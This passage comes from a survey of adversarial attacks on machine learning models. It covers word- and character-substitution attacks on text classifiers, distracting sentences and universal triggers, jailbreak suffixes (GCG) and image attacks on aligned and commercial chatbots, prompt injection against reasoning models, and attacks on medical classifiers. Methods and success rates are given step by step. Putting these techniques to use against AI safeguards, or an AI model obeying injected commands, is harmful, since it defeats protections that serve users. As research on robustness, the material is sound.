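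The relabelling experiment needs no human judge once the test samples have reliable labels, so it would work for measurements too. But with few samples, a flexible model can memorise wrong labels, as Nakkiran's network did with the squares. Researchers would need to rule out memorisation before attributing the model's fragility to patterns in the data.

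## Attacks on text classifiers and reading systems, 2016 to 2020

An attack on an image can spread its changes over thousands of pixels, each change too slight to notice, but a ten-word sentence has only ten words to alter, and an attentive reader can see every change. Changing a single word can also reverse the meaning, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. From 2016, researchers looked for ways to mislead neural networks that process words in order, which the early spam filters did not do. They soon disagreed about whether the altered sentences kept their original meaning.

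### A gradient step that lands between words

A neural network for text first replaces each word with its embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. An attacker can follow the gradient to change these numbers, but a small step usually produces a list that matches no word. Rounding to the nearest word rarely helps. After a short step, the nearest word is still the original one, and a step long enough to reach another word may go beyond the region where the gradient accurately predicts how the network's output changes.

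In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used only the direction of the gradient to attack a recurrent network, which processes a text one word at a time and carries information forward from each word to the next. The network classified film reviews as positive or negative and represented each word in its 10,000-word dictionary by an embedding of 128 numbers. For a chosen word in a review, the attack calculates whether each of the 128 numbers should rise or fall to lower the score of the current label. It then replaces the word with the dictionary word whose embedding comes closest to making those changes. It repeats this elsewhere in the review until the label changes.

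Changing about 9 words in an average review of 71 words made the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews. However, these were the reviews used to train the network, which classified all of them correctly before the attack but only 78.21% of new ones. The attack also doesn't check meaning or grammar, so a replacement word can lie in the right direction and still be very different from the original. In one altered review, "I wouldn't rent this one" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work.

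### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, left the existing words alone and added a new sentence. Their targets were systems that answer a question about a Wikipedia paragraph by selecting a few words from it. The questions came from SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 such questions. Their main attack, AddSent, has four steps:

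1. Alter the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Ask five crowd workers to correct the statement, and three others to reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

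The attack adds each approved sentence in turn to the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. Jia and Liang measured accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

Jia and Liang also tried three variants. AddOneSent adds a randomly chosen approved sentence without querying the system. AddAny adds ten words that need not form a sentence, and improves them one at a time by querying the system, often thousands of times. AddCommon does the same but can use words from the question only if they are common. The table shows the average F1 of four systems and, where Jia and Liang measured it, of people.

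| Text added to the paragraph | Four systems | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 79.5 |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not tested |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested |

The 13-point drop for people under AddSent overstates how much the added sentences misled them. AddSent counts the worst answer to up to five versions of a paragraph, so one careless slip can lower the score. Only 27.3% of people's new wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% of the systems' new wrong answers.

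Jia and Liang attribute these failures to undersensitivity, the opposite of the problem usually found in image classifiers. The reading systems treated a sentence about NBC as if it answered a question about ABC because the sentence and the question shared most of their words. Jacobsen and colleagues later described a similar problem, excessive invariance, in image networks.

Retraining one system on AddSent examples raised its F1 under that attack from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes two responses to such shortcuts. One is a version of AddSent with more varied sentences,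 and the other is SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that have no answer in the paragraph.

### Estimating every possible swap

An attacker can also misspell words, since people usually understand a text with a few wrong letters. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, developed a white-box attack that finds the most damaging misspellings quickly. It represents each character as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character present and 0 for all the others. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from one entry to the other, so the loss J changes by approximately

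∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two characters at that position. Like FGSM, this treats the model as linear around the input. One forward and one backward pass through the network provide the estimate for every swap in the text. With 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, there are 13,800 possible swaps, and measuring each one exactly would take a separate run of the model.

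HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, because the later characters in the word move by one place. It looks for changes that work well together by keeping the ten most promising combinations at each step and extending them.

The attack targeted a network that sorted news stories into four topics by processing their characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto switched the predicted topic from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. The attack succeeded on 98.16% of the test stories, typically by changing about 4% of the characters. People's median accuracy at labelling the stories fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. A network that builds its representation of a word from the letters may confuse a misspelled word with an unrelated one. After "past" was changed to "pas!t", its closest neighbours in the network included "pasture"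 and "pastor".

Adversarial training with HotFlip examples reduced the attack success rate to 69.32% and lowered the error on unaltered stories from 8.27% to 7.65%. Adding noise to the embeddings during training reduced the success rate only to 87.43%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues had much less success when they swapped whole words in film reviews. They allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. With one or two swaps, they found adversarial examples for 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a remark about the film's title changed the label of a negative review to positive.

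### Breeding sentences from synonyms

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, allowed more substitutions and searched for them with a genetic algorithm, a population search similar to the one in the one-pixel attack. The attack is black-box and uses the model's confidence scores. To alter a sentence, it

1. picks a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms;
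2. finds up to eight close words, using embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart;
3. keeps the four that a language model rates as the best fit for the surrounding words;
4. inserts the one that most increases the score of the target label.

The first generation consists of 60 versions of the original sentence, each altered in this way. If none has the target label, the highest-scoring version survives unchanged and "children" replace the others. Each child takes each word at random from one of two parents and is then altered again. Higher-scoring versions are more likely to become parents. The search stops after at most 20 generations.

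On film reviews, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed an average of 14.7% of the words. A simpler search that made one change at a time succeeded 52% of the time. In one review, replacing "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" and making two other substitutions changed the label from negative to positive. The attack also succeeded 70% of the time on textual entailment, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences in this task were only about nine words long.

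Twenty volunteers gave the altered reviews their original label 92.3% of the time. When Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial examples to the training data, the new model classified nearly all of those examples correctly but was no more robust on test reviews. This was a weak form of adversarial training, since the examples did not change as the new model learned.

Genetic search is still used. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) uses it to replace words with synonyms, aiming to change as few words as possible.

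### One sentence through TextFooler

A genetic search needs thousands of queries for a long text. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a faster black-box attack that changes the most influential words first. One of the paper's examples is a line from a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

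TextFooler ranks the words by deleting each one in turn and measuring how far the score for "negative" falls. If a deletion changes the label, TextFooler also counts the rise in the new label's score. It then ignores function words such as "the" and "in", because replacing them would damage the grammar.

To find substitutes for the top-ranked word, the attack collects up to 50 words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The attack then keeps only the words with the same part of speech as the original.

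To preserve the sentence's meaning, the attack tries each substitute in the sentence and compares the versions before and after the swap using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. It discards any substitute that makes the two lists too dissimilar.

If any remaining substitutes change the label, TextFooler picks whichever of them keeps the sentence most similar to the original, then stops. Otherwise, it keeps the substitute that lowers the "negative" score most and moves on to the next word.

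Jin and colleagues print only the first and last versions of this sentence, so the scores in the table are made up to illustrate the procedure. The score for "negative" starts at 0.92.

| Word | Fall in score when deleted | Substitute | Score for "negative" after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| contrived | 0.30 | engineered | 0.74 |
| situations | 0.14 | circumstances | 0.61 |
| totally | 0.11 | fully | 0.46 |

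The third swap lowers the score below one half, so the label changes to "positive" and the search ends. The sentence is now "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality," which a reader would still take as a complaint.

The main target was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them, and researchers then train it further for a particular task. On short film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words. Changing the same number of words chosen at random, rather than by ranking, reduced accuracy only to 68.3%.

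How well attacks transferred between models depended on the task. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the long film reviews when the attack had targeted a convolutional network. For short entailment sentences, models correctly classified between 49.4% and 67.7% of the examples made for other models.

### Using BERT against itself

TextFooler takes its substitutes from a fixed list of neighbours, whatever the rest of the sentence contains. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a second copy of BERT to suggest words that fit the context. The attack ranks words by masking each one, instead of deleting it, and measuring the fall in the correct label's logit. It then gives the complete sentence to the second copy of BERT and takes the most likely words at each position. Leaving the original word visible makes the suggestions closer to it. If the attack masked "cat" in "I like the cat",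 BERT could just as easily suggest "dog".

When BERT splits a rare word into several pieces, the attack tries combinations of replacement pieces and keeps the most plausible ones. It then replaces words in ranked order, as TextFooler does, until the label changes. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each attack, with the percentage of words changed in brackets.

| Texts | Before attack | Genetic search | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
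|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 90.9 | 45.7 (4.9) | 13.6 (6.1) | 11.4 (4.4) |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 95.6 | 31.0 (10.1) | 6.6 (12.8) | 5.1 (4.1) |
| News topics (AG) | 94.2 | 51 (16.9) | 12.5 (22.0) | 10.6 (15.4) |
| Fake news | 97.8 | 58.3 (1.1) | 19.3 (11.7) | 15.5 (1.1) |

BERT-Attack also needed the fewest queries, an average of 454 for a long film review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler and 6,493 for the genetic search.

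The results were less favourable in the human checks, where people's accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on film reviews and from 90% to 70% on entailment pairs. Li and colleagues suggest that the second drop occurred because the original pairs share many words, so changing a shared word makes the relation harder to judge. They also admit that BERT sometimes suggests antonyms or unrelated words. Researchers later reused several of these text attacks on models that process DNA, which is also a sequence of discrete symbols.

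### Triggers that work on any text

All the synonym attacks search for new substitutions for each text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a short phrase that would mislead a model when added to any input, much as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had built a single perturbation that worked on most images.

The search starts with a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts and computes the average gradient of the loss for the label the attacker wants. At each position, it looks for the word whose embedding e′ minimises

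(e′ − e)ᵀ ∇ₑL,

where e is the current embedding and L is that loss. This is HotFlip's estimate applied to a whole batch. The search tests the best candidates on the batch, keeps the most effective phrases, and repeats.

Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express a positive or negative judgment, to rule out obvious triggers such as "amazing". The search produced the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger reduced it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

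On entailment pairs, placing "nobody" before the second sentence reduced one model's accuracy on true entailments from 89.49% to 0.03%. The accuracy of a second model, which was not used in the search for the word, fell from 90.88% to 0.50%. The attack worked because "nobody" appeared disproportionately often in training sentences labelled as contradictions. Other words strongly correlated with that label, such as "no" and "tv", worked almost as well and could be found without the search. Like the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues, these words help to predict the labels in the data set, but people can see them and recognise that the connection is accidental.

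Such word associations could not fully explain the triggers for SQuAD. Wallace and colleagues built a trigger for "why" questions around a violent phrase they chose. Their abstract reports that 72% of these questions were answered with the phrase, but that figure comes from a shortened trigger tested on a different model. The model used to search for the trigger gave the phrase as its answer to 31.6% of them.

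They also attacked GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. A trigger of six word pieces led to explicitly racist text in 63% of 100 samples. The same trigger led to such text in 58% of samples from a model three times as large.

*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes that people can easily spot such meaningless phrases. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes their lack of meaning to choosing each word separately, and describes later work that generates the whole phrase at once.

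### Do the altered sentences keep their meaning?

Jin and colleagues reported that judges gave 92% of altered film reviews the original label and rated their similarity to the originals at 0.91 out of 1. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) suspected that asking about similarity was a mistake, since people may call two sentences similar just because they differ by a few words. They instead asked people to rate their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of 4.

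TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and the genetic search's averaged 2.70. In one TextFooler example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic search's. Judges correctly told altered short reviews from real ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

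Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. They raised the required cosine similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and rejected any substitution that introduced a grammatical error. The average rating for preserving meaning rose to about 4, but the attack success rate against BERT fell sharply.

| Texts | Success with original limits (%) | Success with stricter limits (%) |
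|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| Entailment pairs (SNLI) | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Entailment pairs (MNLI) | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Without it, the attack success rate on long film reviews went back up to 87.1%, while removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%.

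Looser limits also explain why TextFooler had appeared better than the genetic search. Jin and colleagues had reported success rates on entailment pairs of 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic search. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on short film reviews under the same limits, using *TextAttack* (2020), a shared toolkit with rebuilt versions of published attacks. With TextFooler's limits, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's search 91.1%. With the stricter limits, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic search needed more than 40 times as many queries.

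Strict limits also reject some harmless substitutions, so the success rates of 5 to 15% probably understate how many texts have a valid adversarial example. Some of the examples that pass these limits are convincing. In one, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" made BERT label the sentence as positive.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues examined four word-substitution attacks in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) and concluded that 96% to 99% of the altered texts did not preserve the original meaning. An extra processing step reduced the attacks' success rates to below 5%.

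But an adversarial example needs to keep only its true label, and a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) tested labels and meaning separately, asking 378 people about more than 3,000 short reviews, some original and some altered by nine attacks. People gave the correct label to 88.78% of the original reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones. They therefore gave the wrong label to 28.14% of the altered reviews, but the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of that, because people would have made many of the mistakes anyway.

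How accurately people labelled the adversarial examples depended heavily on the attack. They labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's examples correctly, which was not significantly different from their accuracy on the originals. Accuracy fell to 71.1% for BERT-Attack and to 55.4%, close to guessing, for two other attacks that take substitutes from a language model. A substitute that fits the context can easily have the opposite meaning to the original word. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that people suspected a computer had altered 60.33% of the adversarial examples, compared with 21.43% of the originals. This matters for phishing messages and fake news, which have to convince a reader after they get past a filter.

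Imprecise synonyms do more damage when the correct label depends on exact wording. Jin and colleagues point out that changing "kid" to "girl" doesn't change a sentence's sentiment but can change whether the sentence follows from another one. In *AdvExpander* (2020), the accuracy of people judging whether two questions had the same meaning fell to 71.5% on TextFooler's examples. Most of the decline came from poor substitutes, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

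## Large language models and models that also read images, 2023 to 2026

Most text attacks before 2020 targeted classifiers, so researchers could count successes by comparing the predicted label with the correct one. A chatbot writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many different replies may be wrong. The attacker therefore aims for a kind of output, such as an insult or an answer to a request that the model should refuse. Researchers may check replies for such output by hand, with a list of forbidden words or with another language model, and mistakes in this check distort the attack success rate.

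An attacker who is also the user does not need to keep the prompt natural or close to an original. In this case, the attack budget is usually the number of tokens the attacker may add.

### Weak attacks on text, strong attacks on images

Developers align chatbots by training them to be helpful and to avoid harmful replies. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested whether this training withstands an attacker who may add up to 30 tokens to a harmless conversation. The attacker tried to make the model produce a particular toxic phrase, and an attack counted as successful if the reply contained that phrase. This test sometimes overstated the attacker's success. For example, it counted a reply as toxic when the chatbot Vicuna swore, then said it was joking and offered polite help.

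ARCA, the stronger of two existing attacks, succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 when the added tokens came after the user's question. It succeeded 61% of the time on a LLaMA chat model without alignment training, and 8% of the time on Vicuna, an aligned version of LLaMA. The other attack, GBDA, succeeded 16%, 10% and 1% of the time on the same three models.

The attacks ARCA and GBDA failed against Vicuna, either because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were too weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on cases known to have a solution. They tried huge numbers of texts on GPT-2 to find some that produced rare continuations, then checked whether the attacks could find any text that produced the same ones. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but a closing bracket becomes likely if "The first name [" comes before "Barack". ARCA solved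 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Their failure against Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that it was robust.

Multimodal models, which accept both images and text, are easier to attack through the image than through the text. A vision encoder turns the image into embeddings that the language model processes alongside those of the words. An attacker who has the model's parameters can use the gradient to adjust the pixels directly, without having to find real words. PGD made all four multimodal models in the study produce the chosen toxic text every time.

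The attack started from random noise and had practically no limit on the perturbation, so the 100% success rate does not show that it could fool a model without visibly changing a photograph. But the average L2 distance was small, from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, although these distances suggest a factor of three to five.

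They conjectured that better text attacks would also defeat aligned models. A month later, Andy Zou and colleagues presented such an attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a suffix, a short string added to the end of a request, that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. GCG builds on HotFlip and universal triggers. The suffixes it found worked on many requests and transferred to models not used in the search. Researchers have since used GCG to measure robustness on tasks with clear right answers, where judging whether an attack succeeded is less of a problem.

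### Language models as classifiers

A language model can classify a text without being trained for that task if its prompt contains instructions. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) calls a model used this way a zero-shot classifier.

Some newer models return only a decision. Jev, for example, returns a probability, one of several options or a level on a scale. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev on 862 questions about material such as support requests and insurance claims. In most of its twelve attacks, another language model proposed edits and used Jev's answers to improve them. The attacks targeted only decisions that Jev had originally got right, and language models reviewed the edits to remove any that changed what the correct answer should be. The table gives results for eight of the attacks.

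| Change to the input | Correct decisions reversed (%) |
|---|---|
| None (same request again) | 0.17 |
| Options in a new order | 2.4 |
| Paraphrased sentence | 8.0 |
| Synonyms | 9.1 |
| Altered characters | 24.1 |
| Someone's opinion about the answer | 57.5 |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4 |
| Flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2 |
| Command to give a wrong answer | 92.0 |

One question asked how many disposable virtual cards a customer could create per day, and the correct category was "limit". Jev still chose "limit" with full confidence after the attacker changed characters, words and sentences in the question. When the attacker added an argument that the direct answer must be the account balance, Jev switched to "balance" with at least 0.96 confidence. Added sentences also misled the reading comprehension systems that Jia and Liang attacked in 2017.

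Replacing words with synonyms still fools older classifiers. *SEP-Attack* (2026) reports success rates close to 100% against BERT and two smaller networks on long film reviews. The difference from Jev's 9.1% may be due more to the rules on what an attack may change than to the models, since the strict limits of Morris and colleagues reduced TextFooler's success rate against BERT to a similar level.

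The review of altered inputs also had a large effect in the Jev study. Adding wrong options that closely resembled the right one appeared to reverse 38.4% of decisions, but this fell to 8.3% once the review had removed invalid cases. The review also rejected more than half of the "irrelevant" backgrounds, often because they were relevant to the question. Any that it missed would inflate the 67.4% figure. The reference answers are another weakness, since 586 of the 862 were Jev's own stable answers, although three AI agents that were not shown these answers agreed with 98.8% of them.

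The altered inputs also reversed between 34.0% and 51.7% of the correct decisions that eight open models had made, without further search. On a sample of cases, the full search reversed 43.2% of Jev's decisions, while a single proposed edit reversed 13.1%, so a test with fixed edits would have missed most of the failures.

### Model size and adversarial training

Larger language models are usually more accurate, but they are not always harder to fool. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers from two model families: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. They then used GCG to add ten tokens to the end of each text. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded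 more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

Other studies disagree in the same way:

- *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) examined 21 models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Among those that could do the task well, models with greater capacity withstood stronger attacks.
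- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score the quality of a reply. Inserted sentences misled larger models more often, while a middle-sized model was generally the most robust.
- *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) asked three Qwen3.5 models to identify hate speech. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy rose from 64.79% to 78.80% on ordinary inputs but fell from 42.58% to 19.64% when an attacker added a rebuttal. The smallest model did better under attack largely because it called almost everything hateful.

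Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect than model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarially trained image classifiers typically lose several points of accuracy. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) also found that the robustness of search models changed predictably with size only after adversarial training.

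The protection depended on where the added tokens appeared. Howe and colleagues trained their models against tokens added at the end of the text. When the tokens came nine-tenths of the way through instead, the larger models kept most of their robustness, but the smaller ones kept less. No model reliably stayed robust when the tokens came at the beginning. Jia and Liang's retrained reading system had failed in much the same way when they moved the distracting sentence.

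At every model size Howe and colleagues tested, if the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate with less than twice the computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that very large models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend, but that depends on the trend continuing beyond the sizes they tested.

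### More reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they can use more computation on harder problems. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini from attacks. In one experiment, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. With the attacker's resources fixed, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, although neither model had received adversarial training for the task. In some cases the success rate rose at first, probably because producing the answer the attacker wants also takes some calculation.

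More reasoning did not reduce the attack success rate when the attacker could rephrase a harmful request. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which compared the reply with the original request even when the rephrased request no longer clearly broke the rules.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also benefit from longer reasoning. But if the reasoning steps are accessible, longer reasoning consistently makes a model less robust. Hu and colleagues compared a decision model with a version that had extra training to reason. Under attack, the reasoning version's error rate was 2.6 percentage points higher, and the entire increase came from commands in the input.

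More reasoning helps less with images. On 200 pictures altered with a budget of 16/255 to fool Google's Bard, a version of o1 that reads images was wrong 46% of the time, and 39% with the most reasoning. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suspected that reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the altered picture. They tested three versions of LLaVA on the same 200 pictures, with and without written reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent.

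| Adversarial training | Clean | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| Light | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Extensive | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

McDonald and colleagues emphasise that the gain on attacked pictures was statistically significant only for the two adversarially trained versions. This is weaker support than it seems, because gains of 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points do not differ much with only 200 pictures. The attack also had no effect on the extensively trained version's accuracy, so its gain was the ordinary benefit of reasoning. Two much larger models without adversarial training, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, gained 5 and 0.5 points.

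Stronger evidence came from a white-box test in which the attacker had 100 PGD steps and a very large budget of 64/255 to make the model misdescribe an object that the prompt described correctly. Repeating the correct description five times raised the average number of steps needed from 25.4 to 63.2 for the version with extensive adversarial training, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the version without it. The extra computation in this test went into processing a longer prompt, not into reasoning. In another experiment, a model that could reason at length about each picture became significantly more robust only after its vision encoder was adversarially trained.

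*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen-VL also remained vulnerable when it used reasoning. On one set of visual questions, its accuracy fell from 72.67% to 54.00% under random perturbations and to 10.89% under a white-box attack.

For mathematics problems, robustness may depend more on the problem than on the model. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) examined whether four open models that answered a problem correctly still did so after it was reworded without changing the solution. In all 20 comparisons of two models on the same problem, either both still answered correctly or neither did.

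### Commercial models in 2026

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with strong adaptive attacks, and none proved robust. Image attacks also still work on commercial models, even when the attacker has no access to their parameters. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 pictures so that five open models represented each one like a different, chosen picture. They then asked commercial models to describe the altered pictures. An attack counted as a success if GPT-4o judged the description similar enough to that of the chosen picture. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one for CIFAR-10.

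The table gives attack success rates in percent. The second column shows the higher of the rates for the two strongest earlier attacks. The team tested the three newer models, marked with an asterisk, in August 2026.

| Model | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol* | 32.3 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5* | 68.3 | 75.6 |
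| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash* | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The weakest attack in the study scored about 0.1% on the older commercial models, so the judge evidently did not report success at random. Simple defences helped only partly. In a smaller test on six of those models, JPEG compression lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the best of six defences lowered it to 58.7%.

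*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than small GPT-4.1 models against altered pairs of pictures and text. In Jia and colleagues' results, the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were also somewhat harder to fool than their predecessors, while Google's was slightly easier. In all three families, though, the choice of attack changed the success rate more than the choice of model version did. At the end of 2026, a low success rate against a commercial model may therefore still mean only that nobody has published a better attack.

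## From medical images to gene expression, 2018 to 2023

Medical images, unlike everyday photographs, take a specialist to read, and specialists sometimes disagree. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, warned that an attacker could choose to alter only borderline cases, where even an expert reviewer would struggle to prove the model wrong. They attacked three classifiers, one each for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and skin cancer, using either PGD with ε = 0.02 or a visible patch that works on any image. They developed the black-box attacks on a second network of the same design. The table shows accuracy in percent.

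| Images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| PGD, white-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.37 |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) described possible motives for such attacks. If a US insurer required a classifier to confirm that a mole was dangerous before paying for its removal, a dishonest clinic could alter the picture. A drug company could alter scans taken after treatment. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no such attack in health care, although clinics already commonly billed for more expensive services than they provided. Slee (2019) replied in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* that the paper's recommendations might do more harm than good, because adversarial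 examples resemble the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes.

Ordinary PGD leaves square steps in heart recordings that no heart would produce. Han, Hu and colleagues smoothed the perturbation by averaging its values at neighbouring moments, and used PGD to adjust the values before smoothing (*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, 2019; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020). The attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the recordings it had classified correctly. Two specialists judged that, on average, 246.5 of 250 altered recordings still belonged to the same class as the original. They could tell an altered recording from its original 62% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary PGD.

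*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues, 2022) compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Both models identified types of kidney cancer on tissue slides with an AUROC of 0.96 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). PGD with ε = 0.0015 lowered this to 0.429 for the convolutional network and 0.827 for the transformer. Adversarial training raised these figures to 0.932 and 0.906.

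At this budget, PGD succeeded 50.2% of the time against the convolutional network and 14.4% against the transformer. The difference is a factor of about 3.5, although Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues call transformers "orders of magnitude" more robust. With ε = 0.1, PGD succeeded more than 60% of the time against both. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) lowered the accuracy of one transformer-based model from 97.37% to 12.27% with a single noise pattern that changed no pixel by more than 20 brightness steps.

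### Turning one tissue into another

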